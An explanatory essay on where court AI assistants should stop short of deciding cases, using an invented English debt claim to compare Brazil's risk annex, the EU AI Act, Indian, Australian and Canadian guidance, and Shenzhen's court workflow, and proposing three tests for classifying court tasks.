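# Keeping clerical help separate from adjudication in court AI assistants

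## What court assistants do and what counts as deciding a case

A court AI assistant is software that does part of the work around a court case. It may transcribe a hearing, blank out names before a judgment goes online, summarise a file, look for earlier rulings on the same point, or draft an order. Court staff and judges' junior lawyers used to do most of these jobs, and they had no power to decide who won. A court that installs an assistant must avoid accidentally giving the software that power.

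The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body, keeps a public catalogue of court technology. Its *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 tools, 51 of them new in 2025. Of the new tools, 33 are listed under "decision support", which includes software for summarising texts and for calculating sentencing or compensation scales. Only five do recording, transcription or translation. Many tools are listed under two headings. CEPEJ had no reports of courts using machines to decide cases without human supervision. The catalogue gives little information about daily use, but 33 of 43 states answered a questionnaire for CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). Of those that answered, 46% reported generative AI in their courts, mostly for summarising documents and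 other editorial help.

### One claim from filing to judgment

An invented case shows who does what. Harlow Roofing retiled a house in England for its owner, Mrs Dunn, and billed her £8,400, due on 1 March 2019. She has not paid, and on 2 September 2025 the firm files a claim in the County Court.

Court staff check the form and the fee, give the claim a number and issue it. Rule 2.5 of the Civil Procedure Rules, published by the Ministry of Justice, lets a court officer perform acts "of a formal or administrative character". Rule 2.4 reserves the court's other acts for judges unless another provision makes an exception.

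When Mrs Dunn files a defence, court staff add it to the file. If either side asks for more time, or for documents the other side is holding back, a judge normally has to rule on the request. Legally qualified staff, called legal advisers, may make a few decisions themselves, such as whether to grant a first request for more time to deliver the claim form to the defendant. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 2E*, a party who dislikes a legal adviser's decision has 14 days to ask a district judge to reconsider it.

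Staff then find a date and a room and tell the parties. The judge reads the papers, hears Mrs Dunn and the firm's director, decides whom to believe, works out what the law requires on those facts, and gives judgment with reasons. Staff send out the order.

The judge's part of this work is *adjudication*, which means finding the facts, applying the law to them, exercising discretion and giving the reasons that decide a case. Staff mostly do *clerical tasks*, which are court work whose correct result does not depend on a view of who should win. For example, the accuracy of a transcript does not depend on who deserves the £8,400. A *preparatory task* is work that is done before or around a decision and can influence it, such as summarising the file, selecting precedents (earlier rulings that guide the court) or drafting. The *boundary* is the line a court sets between what its assistant may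 do and what only the judge may do.

How routine a task looks is a poor guide to whether court staff can do it. The legal blog Abusive Discretion reports that a Family Court judge asked an ethics committee which steps staff could handle. One was "joining issue", the formal step that marks a case as ready for adjudication. Although this sounds clerical, the committee held that it was a judicial function.

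The same doubt applies to software that only organises material. In *The Order of Work*, Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, describes an assistant for judges' chambers that builds a timeline of the disputed events, sets out the competing arguments and lists the exhibits with a short summary of each. Schlegel rightly stresses that the system does not evaluate the merits, and by the definitions above, building a timeline is a preparatory task. But a timeline has to leave most things out, and the omissions may matter more to one side than to the other.

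Official bodies disagree about using AI for legal research. Canada's Action Committee, which advises courts on modernisation, puts legal research and analysis among the lower-risk uses of AI, along with administration. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising as a useful task but legal research as one that is not recommended. Formal risk categories are meant to settle such disagreements.

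### How an assistant produces its text

Most of the newer assistants run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The model takes the user's instruction and any documents, computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. It writes a summary of Mrs Dunn's file the same way it would write a poem. The process itself has no step that checks a finished sentence against the file, which is why a model can produce a *hallucination*, an invented claim presented as fact.

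Retrieval gives the model real legal material to write from. *VERDICT* (2026), a research system for predicting judgments, first extracts the key facts from the case file. It turns those facts into a long list of numbers, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and fetches from a library the statutes whose lists are closest. The designer chooses how many statutes it fetches. A language model then discards the poor matches, and another model writes a draft from the facts and the remaining statutes. A search tool for case law can work the same way, with past judgments in the library.

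Retrieving sources makes AI tools invent information less often, but doesn't stop it. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report by the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, cites a study by Varun Magesh and others. The study found that research tools then offered by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

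*VERDICT* calls its fact-extraction component the "Court Clerk Agent". One of the agent's tasks is to pick out the facts that bear on criminal intent. Despite the name, this is not a clerical task, because a prosecutor and a defence lawyer would pick different facts.

### How clerical-looking output changes a ruling

Eleven of the twelve paragraphs in Mrs Dunn's defence are about a leak, with dates and photographs. In the twelfth, she argues in one sentence that the firm sued too late. English law gives a creditor six years to sue on an ordinary contract. Here that period began on 1 March 2019 and ended before the firm filed its claim. The firm relies on an email Mrs Dunn sent in November 2021, with her name at the bottom, that read "I haven't forgotten the balance, but the leak comes first." A debtor who acknowledges a debt in signed writing restarts the six-year period. If the email was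 an acknowledgement, the claim is in time and the judge has to deal with the leak; otherwise, Mrs Dunn wins outright.

Now suppose the judge asks an assistant for a one-page summary, and it covers the tiles, the leak and the photographs but leaves out paragraph twelve. Every sentence is true, so a proofreader will find no mistake. The judge prepares for a trial about a leak, and the point that could have ended the claim may never come up unless Mrs Dunn, who has no lawyer, thinks to press it. Satterthwaite gives the same example of a summary that leaves out or plays down part of the evidence, and she finds it "extremely difficult" in practice to separate tools that assist judges from tools that can interfere in decisions.

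The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's remedy, that judges must always read the underlying documents, works if judges follow it. But Satterthwaite also points out that a judge who repeats the tool's work by hand loses the time the tool was supposed to save, so a busy judge has an ongoing reason to skip the reading.

Suppose the judge does read paragraph twelve, and asks the assistant for cases in which an email acknowledging a debt restarted the six years. The software ranks judgments by how closely they match the request. The top results are likely to be judgments holding that an email *did* restart the clock, because the request described that outcome. Judgments that went the other way may be mainly about vague wording or a dispute over the sum, and so rank lower. If K is five, the judge may see five rulings for the firm and none for Mrs Dunn. All five are genuine and correctly cited, so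 a check for hallucinated cases would pass them.

The judge might instead ask the assistant for a draft judgment before forming a view. A draft judgment needs an outcome, and this one orders Mrs Dunn to pay £8,400. The judge is then editing a decision that the assistant has proposed, and two known tendencies favour keeping its outcome. *Anchoring* is the tendency for a first figure, draft or suggestion to influence a later judgment, and it can arise whoever wrote the draft. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Experiments are needed to establish how strongly either one affects judges.

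Deciding a case before using AI to write the opinion does not entirely keep AI out of the decision. In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, the law professor Richard Re (2024) separates the legal rule, the result and the written opinion, and asks whether the judge works alone, takes guidance from AI or delegates to it on each. He imagines a judge who settles the rule and the result alone but changes her mind about both while writing with an AI tool, so the help she wanted with the prose also affects the outcome.

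Judges sometimes report that an opinion "will not write" and reconsider, which can be a good thing. *The Role of Judicial Assistants* (2019), a report on human assistants by the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), another Council of Europe body, warns that a judge who forms a preliminary view and hands over the drafting may never do the detailed work that would have shown the view to be wrong. If Mrs Dunn's judge tried to explain in her own words why "I haven't forgotten the balance" admits a debt of £8,400, she might find that she can't. She could miss the problem if a language model drafted that paragraph, because it will write fluently for either side.

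### Why the decision has to stay with the judge

Part of the answer is legal authority. When the English rules let someone other than a judge decide something, a specific provision sets the limits, and decisions by legal advisers can go back to a district judge. A judge who adopts an assistant's reading of the email without forming her own gives away the same power without any such limit or route back to a judge. CEPEJ states a broad principle that courts should not delegate decision-making, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI, but this is guidance and does not bind anyone by itself.

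Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives the parties the right to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, and the CCJE notes that a human judicial assistant is not part of that tribunal. Satterthwaite goes further and interprets the right as requiring access to a human judge. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions. In practice, Mrs Dunn can argue with the judge about her email but cannot challenge a ranked list of five cases that she has never seen. She may never learn of the list, because judges in England and Wales generally have no duty to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment.

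Re explains that people expect the deciding court itself to justify its ruling, and that it is not enough for a party or a commentator to be able to justify it afterwards. He also warns that an automatically generated explanation may have nothing to do with the basis for the decision. If so, an appeal court would be reviewing an argument that nobody had relied on.

The objections from authority, hearing and reasons would apply even to an assistant that was flawless at law. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises against AI legal analysis for a different reason, which is that public chatbots do not produce convincing reasoning. That objection weakens as models improve. Some courts also worry about public confidence. In a February 2026 ruling, reprinted in part in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the US appeals judge Edith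 Jones quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not come to think that federal judges outsource their judgment.

### The comparison with human law clerks

Judges have long signed opinions that others drafted. In the United States, law clerks, who are lawyers working for a particular judge, write most first drafts. Above the Law's *Should Judges Write Their Own Opinions* (2016) cites a study that put the share of federal judges who delegate drafting as high as 95%. Re compares a judge's chambers to an art studio where the master signs the apprentices' work. The Daily Journal column *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* argues that every objection to AI in the courthouse applies equally to clerks. American judges have revised and signed clerks' memos and tentative rulings for over a century, it says, and nobody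 called that an abdication.

The column is right that if a ruling belonged to the judge only when the judge had written the words, most American federal rulings would fail the test. But long use does not make it harmless to have assistants draft rulings, and the practice is not universal. The CCJE, a body of European judges, found that many European states let assistants draft judgments, while Ireland and the United Kingdom did not. It warns that drafts and memos by human assistants can anchor a judge, says this danger may be greatest when the assistant writes without the judge's guidance, and wants more caution the closer an assistant comes to the decision.

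Software makes the problem larger because it can produce more drafts without giving the judge more time to read them. The CCJE advises courts to keep the number of assistants per judge low enough for the judge to review their work carefully. That advice assumes that drafts are slow to write. A language model can write them in very little time, and Re expects instant explanations even for the many rulings that now come with none.

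A clerk who tends to overlook time limits also affects only one judge's cases, and only until the clerk leaves. AI assistants vary much less than clerks do. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) announced in April of that year that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was available on the devices of judges across England and Wales. Italy's judicial council has since cleared Microsoft 365 Copilot for use on court documents, subject to corrections, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Justice*. Among the states that told CEPEJ their courts used generative AI, 74% named off-the-shelf products. A product that tends to leave out one-sentence defences will do so in every court that uses it, possibly including the court that hears the appeal.

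Buying from several suppliers may help less than one would hope. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study based on European Court of Human Rights cases, three language models graded pieces of legal reasoning. The models agreed with one another far more than the human graders did among themselves, which the study attributes to a pattern the models share. This only hints at how models would decide cases, because the study had them grade reasoning rather than make rulings.

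Finally, the CCJE expects human assistants to disclose conflicts of interest and keep confidences, and recommends that states consider letting parties challenge an assistant's involvement. Software has no professional duties, so responsibility falls on the judge, the court and the supplier.

A good clerk also speaks up. Schlegel writes in *The Tool Followed My Instructions* that an experienced one "can see the question behind the question" without waiting for a prompt. Reading Mrs Dunn's file, such a clerk would ask whether anyone had dealt with paragraph twelve. Yet Schlegel does not want software that invents issues or acts as if it knew better than the judge. It is hard to have both, because an assistant free to raise new points has begun to shape what the case is about, but if it keeps strictly to its instructions, it may not mention a missed defence.

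## Sorting court tasks by their effect on the ruling

A court can settle many of these questions before it switches an assistant on by deciding, task by task, what the software may do. Brazil's rulebook for AI in courts, the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025), does this in some detail. It forbids some tools and classifies others as high-risk or low-risk. The court that builds or buys a tool rates it first. A national committee can change the rating, on its own initiative or when someone gives it a good reason.

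### Brazil's risk annex

Article 10 bans four kinds of tool. Courts may not build or use software whose proposals nobody can review or change. They may not justify rulings with software that assesses people's character or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending. They also may not rank people by behaviour, social position or personality to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are, or use biometric emotion recognition. The Portuguese original, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), also bans personal profiling as a basis for decisions in labour cases, a clause missing from the English translation.

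An annex then lists five high-risk purposes (HR) and eight low-risk ones (LR).

| Code | Purpose | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
| HR1 | Identifying profiles or behaviour patterns of people or groups | Not high-risk if objective criteria mark the situation as low-risk or controlled |
| HR2 | Assessing whether evidence is adequate, and weighing it, in contested cases | Applies especially where this can directly influence the decision |
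| HR3 | Investigating, evaluating or classifying facts as crimes or other offences | Excludes routine work in carrying out sentences and measures for young offenders |
| HR4 | Reaching conclusive judgments on how a legal rule or precedent applies to particular facts, including the size of damages | None |
| HR5 | Facial or biometric identification to monitor behaviour | Excludes confirming one person's identity, and justified public security work |
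| LR1 | Routine procedural steps and administrative support, including sorting cases, transcribing and summarising documents | A human supervisor oversees the work |
| LR2 | Detecting patterns in decisions, and finding relevant "qualified" precedents (rulings with special legal force) | For internal support and consistent case law; must not replace human evaluation |
| LR3 | Management reports and statistical analysis of rulings, to support judges' decisions | Must not replace human evaluation or pass moral judgment on evidence or people |
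| LR4 | Producing supporting texts for judicial acts | The judge supervises and finalises the document, and the judge's instructions are its basis |
| LR5 | Improving or formatting work that a person has already done, or doing a preparatory task for a high-risk activity | Improvements must leave the substance of the person's work unchanged |
| LR6 | Statistics for judicial policy | Continuous human supervision |
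| LR7 | Transcribing audio and video for judges | A responsible person does the final review |
| LR8 | Anonymising documents | None |

In Brazil, the rules for a court's AI tool depend heavily on whether it is labelled high-risk or low-risk. Judges and staff may use commercial language models to support their decisions, and a judge whose court offers no suitable model may take out a private subscription. But Article 19 bars private or externally developed models from every high-risk purpose, and Article 20 repeats the bar for models that courts buy. A court with a high-risk tool must also assess its impact, publish the findings, enter the tool in a national register before development starts and submit it to regular audits. For a low-risk tool, the court registers a short description before launch and reviews the tool from time to time.

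If the committee moved judgment drafting from LR4 to the high-risk half of the annex, judges could no longer use ChatGPT for it. A court that already pays for a commercial model therefore has a reason to rate its tasks as low-risk, and it makes the first rating itself.

### Mrs Dunn's case under the annex

LR1 lists summarising and transcribing in the same entry, although they go wrong in different ways. Anyone can check a transcript against the recording. But if the judge in Harlow Roofing's claim against Mrs Dunn worked under these rules, a supervisor who read only the one-page summary of Mrs Dunn's file would not notice that the time-limit defence was missing. The annex requires a supervisor but does not require the supervisor to read the file.

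HR4 and LR4 are harder to keep apart. If the judge asks a commercial model whether "I haven't forgotten the balance" acknowledges the debt, she is asking for a conclusive judgment on how a legal rule applies to particular facts, which is HR4, and Article 19 forbids it. If she asks the same model for a draft judgment, the task is LR4, even though the draft has to answer the same question.

Whether LR4 stays separate from HR4 depends on the instructions that LR4 requires. The judge must finalise the document "based on their instructions, especially decisions on preliminary matters and substantive issues". This could mean that AI may help to write judicial acts of every kind, especially decisions on the merits, in which case a judge can get the answer that HR4 rules out simply by asking for a draft. It could also mean that the judge's instructions must contain her decisions on those points.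 The entries then stay separate, because the model writes up a conclusion that the judge has already reached. The Portuguese also allows both readings. A court that adopts the Brazilian scheme should state the second explicitly.

LR5 opens a wider gap. Suppose Mrs Dunn claims damages for a ceiling that the leak ruined. One program extracts the facts about the ceiling, another finds awards in similar cases, and a third calculates that those awards average £1,900 (an invented figure). HR4 expressly covers the size of damages, so software that displayed "award £1,900" would be high-risk. But the three programs' tasks look like preparatory tasks for a high-risk activity, which LR5 makes low-risk, even though the judge sees the same number on her screen.

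Sentencing raises the same problem under LR3. A tool that recommends four years in prison applies the law to particular facts. If it instead reports an average sentence of four years in similar cases, it may pass as statistical analysis, although a judge could easily treat the average as a recommendation.

The resolution provides some ways to correct its risk classifications. Under Article 9, courts must consider a tool's potential uses and possible effect on fundamental rights as well as the annex, and the national committee must review the high-risk list at least once a year. The committee's councillors, judges and court staff can vote. Its members from the bar, the prosecution, the public defenders and civil society, who would be the ones to notice a missing defence, can speak but not vote.

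### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies court tools by the work they are meant to help with. Point 8 of Annex III covers software intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Either kind of help is enough for a tool to be covered, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). High-risk tools are legal, but their providers (the companies or public bodies that supply them) must meet requirements on accuracy, risk and human oversight. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments or passing messages between staff.

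A tool that falls under point 8 can still escape the high-risk rules if it meets one of four conditions in Article 6(3):

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
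- It performs a preparatory task.

A tool that profiles people cannot use any of these exemptions. Providers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, they must still register exempt tools in an EU database, but with less information than before.

The exemption for preparatory tasks resembles Brazil's LR5 but is much narrower. The European Commission reads it together with the Act's general condition that an exempt tool must not materially influence the outcome. A tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case does not qualify. Many ordinary preparatory tasks can by their nature influence a ruling, so they would stay high-risk.

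Brazil and the EU also disagree about human review. Four of Brazil's eight low-risk entries depend on a person supervising or reviewing the work. Under the Commission's draft, a provider cannot make a tool low-risk just by requiring somebody to check its output. The Commission has the better argument, because review is a safeguard against output that might sway a judge and doesn't show that the output lacks that influence.

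The European Commission would also rate linked components as one system, which closes most of the gap in LR5. One of its examples is a tool for repetitive cases that extracts and groups the facts of each claim, finds similar past decisions and suggests text for the ruling. The Commission treats the whole tool as high-risk, although it would consider exempting fact extraction on its own. Even that exemption is generous, because extracting facts means choosing among them, as with VERDICT's "Court Clerk Agent".

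In the Commission's examples, drafting judgments is high-risk and no exemption applies, even for small claims and orders for payment of undisputed debts. The distinction is finer for legal research. A tool that reads the facts of a case and suggests relevant precedents is high-risk, but a database that the judge searches by keyword or area of law counts as a search engine and falls outside point 8.

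When Mrs Dunn's judge looks for rulings on emails and old debts, the software is doing high-risk work if she gives it the case file, but it is a search engine if she types "email acknowledgment debt limitation restarted". Yet a keyword search can be slanted towards the firm in the same way as her original request. The Commission's distinction depends on how much analysis the software does, which is only loosely related to how much the results could influence the judge.

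The Commission also classifies tools that build a timeline of events from the evidence as not high-risk, reasoning that they organise material without evaluating it, but it overlooks the events a timeline leaves out.

A more useful example is software that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions the draft does not address. The Commission would exempt it as an improvement to completed work, as long as it does not suggest answers or assess credibility. In Mrs Dunn's case, it might flag that the draft never mentions the email of November 2021. It could do some of what a good clerk does when she asks about a missed point, and it would do so after the judge had formed her own view.

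These rules do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Obligations for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments also give the EU's central AI Office exclusive power over many tools whose provider also developed the underlying model, except those used in the administration of justice, which national authorities will have to supervise.

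Off-the-shelf products fit this scheme poorly because classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. An office chatbot that its provider does not intend for judicial work falls outside point 8 when it goes on sale, regardless of what a judge later pastes into it. A court that officially gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose may have to take on the provider's duties.

### Bans and broad principles elsewhere

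The April 2026 policy of the High Court in the Indian state of Gujarat bars the use of AI for decision-making, judicial reasoning, drafting orders, preparing judgments and considering bail or sentence, according to ThePrint's *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting* (2026). Scroll's *Gujarat HC bans use of artificial intelligence in judicial decision-making* reports that the ban applies even if a judge reviews the output. CourtBeat News' *Gujarat High Court Bans AI for Core Judicial Functions* (2026) also lists sorting evidence and summarising testimony as forbidden uses. If that is correct, Gujarat forbids some of the tasks that Brazil classifies as low-risk in LR1.

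It is not entirely clear which drafting tasks the Gujarat High Court's AI policy allows. *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making* (Prasad, 2026) lists drafting assistance among the permitted uses, along with research, translation and administration. Gujarat Samachar's *Gujarat High Court releases strict policy on use of Artificial Intelligence* says the policy bans AI from drafting "substantive" orders. An assistant may therefore be allowed to write a routine adjournment notice but not a bail order, and somebody will have to decide which orders are substantive.

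Gujarat's permission for research also lets the judge run the search that returned five rulings for Harlow Roofing. But another Indian court, the Punjab and Haryana High Court, told judicial officers not to use AI tools for writing judgments or for legal research, News Arena India reports.

By contrast, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, part of a study for the Australian state of Victoria, advises against listing permitted and forbidden uses. It recommends that guidelines prohibit AI for judicial decision-making and state that this does not rule out supportive uses. Judges would still have to consider the evidence and submissions themselves.

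The Victorian proposal nevertheless gives examples. It counts chronologies, summaries and "complex single-issue research" as supportive, and calls for caution when AI restructures material or researches complex questions. It might prohibit predictive analytics and AI "assistants" that check and comment on drafts. The proposal might therefore forbid a tool that spots gaps in a finished draft, which the European Commission would exempt. The European view makes more sense in Mrs Dunn's case, because a summary given to the judge before the hearing could hide her best defence, and a check of the draft afterwards could bring it back to the judge's attention.

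Canadian guidance from the Action Committee covers administration, legal analysis and research, which it describes as lower-risk uses. It excludes the hardest tasks, those involving decision-making, evidence and substantive law. It is hard to see, though, how an assistant could analyse the law on acknowledging debts without touching substantive law. The guidance can help a court plan, pilot and retire an AI tool, but it offers little help in deciding whether to use the tool on case files.

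UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, revised its draft guidelines for courts in May 2025. The Victorian Law Reform Commission describes duties that come with using AI. Judges should disclose generative AI used to draft rulings, put the AI's text in quotation marks with a citation, and check outputs before relying on them. Parties should be able to contest decisions that AI supported. Quotation marks would help Mrs Dunn if the ruling contained a paragraph written by a chatbot, but not if the judge had only read a bad summary beforehand, because the summary's words might not appear in the ruling.

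### Three tests for a task

These rules give different answers, but a court can draw three questions from them and put each task through all three.

**Could a different output change the outcome?** This question applies the AI Act's idea of material influence to a single task, by considering what could have happened if the assistant had produced another plausible version of its output. A summary that included paragraph twelve could have won Mrs Dunn the case, but different initials in the anonymised judgment could not have changed the outcome because the judge had already ruled.

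This test is too broad on its own. A transcript that omits the word "not" from a witness's answer can also cause someone to lose a case, and so can a notice with the wrong hearing date. If every task that could affect a ruling counted as a threat to adjudication, an assistant could do almost nothing.

**Does the task need a view of the merits?** A clerical task, by definition, does not. Two careful people who disagreed about who should win would still produce the same transcript, but they would probably write different one-page summaries, because each would have to decide which facts to include. The European Commission similarly does not consider a task narrowly procedural if the software labels documents "useful" or "less useful".

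Before buying anything, a court could test a task by giving it to two clerks working from the same closed files and asking each to imagine acting for a different party. If their outputs match in everything that matters, the task is probably clerical.

Many tasks, such as preparing chronologies and searching for precedents, require choosing what is relevant but not deciding who should win. The table below marks them "in part" rather than "yes" or "no".

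**Can the judge check the output without redoing the work?** A rule that relies on checking will fail in practice if checking takes as long as the task, which is why Satterthwaite's point about lost time matters here.

Errors in what the assistant wrote are usually easy to find. The judge can listen to the two disputed minutes of a recording or look up a cited case. Omissions are harder to find, since the only sure way to learn that a summary has left something out is to read what it summarises. A draft judgment is even harder to check, because the judge can verify its citations in an hour but can't tell whether its reasoning is right until she has worked through the problem herself.

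The answers suggest which class a task belongs to. A task that requires a view on who should win is adjudication, and the judge should keep it. The assistant can do a task that needs no view of the merits and that the judge can easily check, but its work should be checked wherever an error could matter. Tasks marked "in part" are preparatory, and a court that gives them to the assistant needs safeguards beyond an instruction to judges to review the output.

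### Ten tasks compared

The classes below follow from the three tests. The last column compares them with the rules described above.

| Task | Could a different output change the outcome? | Needs a view of the merits? | Can the judge check it without redoing it? | Class | Where the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a hearing | Rarely | No | Yes | Clerical | No clear conflict |
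| Transcribing a hearing | Yes, if it garbles evidence | No | Yes, against the recording | Clerical, with a check | No clear conflict |
| Anonymising a finished judgment | No | No | Yes | Clerical | No clear conflict |
| Sorting new claims by type | Sometimes | No | Yes | Clerical | Low-risk in Brazil; exempt in the EU draft unless the tool also advises on admissibility |
| Building a chronology from the evidence | Yes | In part | Not for omissions | Preparatory | Outside the high-risk class in the EU draft; supportive in Victoria; Gujarat reportedly bars sorting evidence |
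| Summarising the case file | Yes | In part | Not for omissions | Preparatory | Low-risk in Brazil; likely high-risk in the EU draft if the tool picks out legal issues; Gujarat reportedly bars it for testimony |
| Finding precedents from the facts of a case | Yes | In part | Not for omissions | Preparatory | Low-risk in Brazil for qualified precedents; high-risk in the EU draft; research allowed in Gujarat but barred in Punjab and Haryana |
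| Proofreading a finished judgment | Rarely | No | Yes, if the software marks its changes | Clerical, with a check | Low-risk in Brazil; exempt in the EU draft; barred in New South Wales |
| Drafting a judgment after the judge has fixed the outcome | Yes | In part | Citations yes, reasoning no | Preparatory | Low-risk in Brazil; high-risk in the EU draft; barred in Gujarat |
| Proposing a sentence | Yes | Yes | No | Adjudication | High-risk in Brazil, and banned if it rests on predicted reoffending; likely high-risk in the EU; barred in Gujarat |

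The rules mostly agree on the low-stakes tasks at the top of the table, though the wording still matters. The EU draft allows software to assign cases to judges by specialism and workload, but treats the software differently if it also decides whether the court has jurisdiction or whether a panel should sit.

New South Wales tells its judges not to use generative AI to edit or proofread judgments, as the Victorian Law Reform Commission notes, while the EU draft regards such help as close to negligible. The concern behind the ban is reasonable, because rewriting a sentence for clarity can change its legal meaning, but a judge can check a marked-up comma in a second. Under the three tests, a judge could use AI corrections by accepting them one by one, but a request to "make this section more persuasive" would count as drafting.

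Drafting a ruling is a preparatory task only if the judge has already decided the outcome and the main reasons for it. If she asks for a draft without saying who wins, the assistant has to form a view of the merits to write anything useful, and the task becomes adjudication.

### A fixed list or a judgment of effect

A court could require everyone to follow the last table. A clerk could then look up "summary of witness evidence" in a few seconds and get the same answer as a clerk in the next town. Auditors could compare what people did with what was allowed, and parties could read the table too. LiveLaw reports that Gujarat's Chief Justice, Sunita Agarwal, defended her court's strict policy as a way to prevent anything that might erode public trust. A short list of forbidden tasks is easier to trust than a promise to weigh each one.

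Classifying tasks by their effect also gives considerable power to whoever does the classifying. In the EU this will be the provider, who would rather sell an exempt tool than a high-risk one. In Brazil it is initially the court that wants to use the tool. The effect may also be impossible to know in advance. A summary can be harmless in a hundred debt claims and decisive in the next because it omits the one sentence, near the end of the defendant's filing, that contains her winning point.

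The Victorian Law Reform Commission objects to lists because they go out of date. Its comparison of existing guidance gives another reason to doubt them, which is that their entries conflict. Utah allows AI for legal research, Hong Kong and New Zealand ask for extra care, and England and Wales advises against it. Part of the trouble is that "legal research" may mean a keyword search or a machine-written answer to the question in the case, so two courts can list the same term and permit very different things.

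A supplier's update can give an approved tool more influence on the ruling without anyone changing the list. Suppose a court approves a search tool, and an update later lets it read the case file and suggest the leading authorities. It is still listed as a search tool, but it now selects law to match the facts of the case.

Victoria's Supreme Court questioned whether support for judges needs restricting at all. In a submission to the Commission, it argued that a court's reasons stand on their own and that an appeal can correct any error in them. That works for errors that are visible in the reasons. But if the summary dropped Mrs Dunn's time-limit defence and nobody mentioned it afterwards, the judge would still write competent reasons about the leak, and an appeal court might not notice the omission.

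Courts still need a list of tasks even when a proposal leaves it out. The Victorian proposal relies on a public inventory of approved tools and on an assurance framework, a structured risk review that helps courts decide which tools to build, buy or offer to judges. The inventory is already a list, but it names products when it should name tasks.

A court would do better to keep a list and use the three tests to write it. Each entry should name what goes into the software, what comes out, and when the judge sees it. "Legal research" is too vague to enforce, but a clerk can apply, and an auditor can check, an entry such as "search of published judgments using words typed by the judge." If an update lets the software take in the case file as well, the feature no longer matches its entry, and the court should switch it off until it has been put through the tests.

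## How Chinese courts divide the work between judge and model

Chinese courts show why a list entry should specify when the judge sees the software's output. Several use a language model at most stages from filing to judgment, though officially the judge still makes every decision. In some of these courts, the judge seems to decide before the model writes the judgment, while in others she may be approving an outcome the model proposed.

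Workflows vary across Chinese courts. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, sets general principles, and local courts then try out their own systems, as Papagianneas explains in *Smart courts, smart justice?* (2024). Two cities can therefore end up with very different software.

### Shenzhen, from filing to judgment

The best-documented system belongs to the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, which finished building it in June 2024. The Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a research note for Hong Kong legislators about to visit the court, describes each stage.

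When a claim arrives, the system helps check it against the requirements for registering a case. It then organises the documents in the file so the judge can read them faster. To prepare for the hearing, it analyses the case, retrieves rules the court has loaded into it and writes an outline for the hearing.

The assistant is also used during hearings. According to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, it records what each side says, analyses the statements as they come in and points out what is still unclear. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, told the news agency Xinhua that in one complex case it found inconsistencies in loan agreements and interest rates. That led to further questions at the trial, and a long dispute ended after a single hearing.

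The software also prompts the judge to rule on any doubtful points its comparisons find. She decides the outcome and confirms the key information, and the model drafts a judgment to match. She can correct the draft, and the system records the process. Newsgd reports that preparing the document now takes less than five minutes instead of an hour. Another module monitors every stage and warns of possible problems.

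According to this description, the judge decides the outcome before the model drafts the judgment. This is close to a *decide-first order*, a workflow in which the judge records a decision before seeing any AI draft or recommendation. In a *draft-first order*, the judge sees the draft or recommendation before deciding.

However, Shenzhen's system does not fully meet the first definition, because the judge receives the model's analysis of the case and its outline for the hearing before she decides. The outline could leave out a decisive point, as the summary did in Mrs Dunn's case.

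Newsgd also lists generating "judgment reasoning" among the things the system can do during a trial, so a judge may be able to read proposed reasons before she enters her decision. If so, she is no longer deciding first. The court could check its own records to compare when the judge entered the outcome with when the model's first reasons appeared on her screen.

### Decide, generate, revise

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a three-step process in a case study from Shenzhen. The judge makes an initial decision, the model generates reasoning for that decision, and the judge revises the reasoning to produce the final judgment. They expect this pattern to continue however much AI advances, because judges will remain accountable for the result.

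That prediction may be wrong. A judge who is accountable for a ruling has good reason to make sure it is acceptable, but she can do that by checking someone else's proposal, as many American judges do with their clerks' drafts.

Even where the pattern holds, the model writes reasons for whatever the judge has decided, right or wrong, and Liu and Li argue that this may reinforce what she already believed. Their own experiment with judges gave mixed evidence. An earlier study, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), exposed Chinese judges to material meant to make them dislike a defendant. The material had significantly less effect on judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding, whereas delegating the writing of reasons reinforced bias. Shenzhen's order of work makes it harder for the model to choose the winner, but it takes away some of the writing that might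 have changed the judge's mind.

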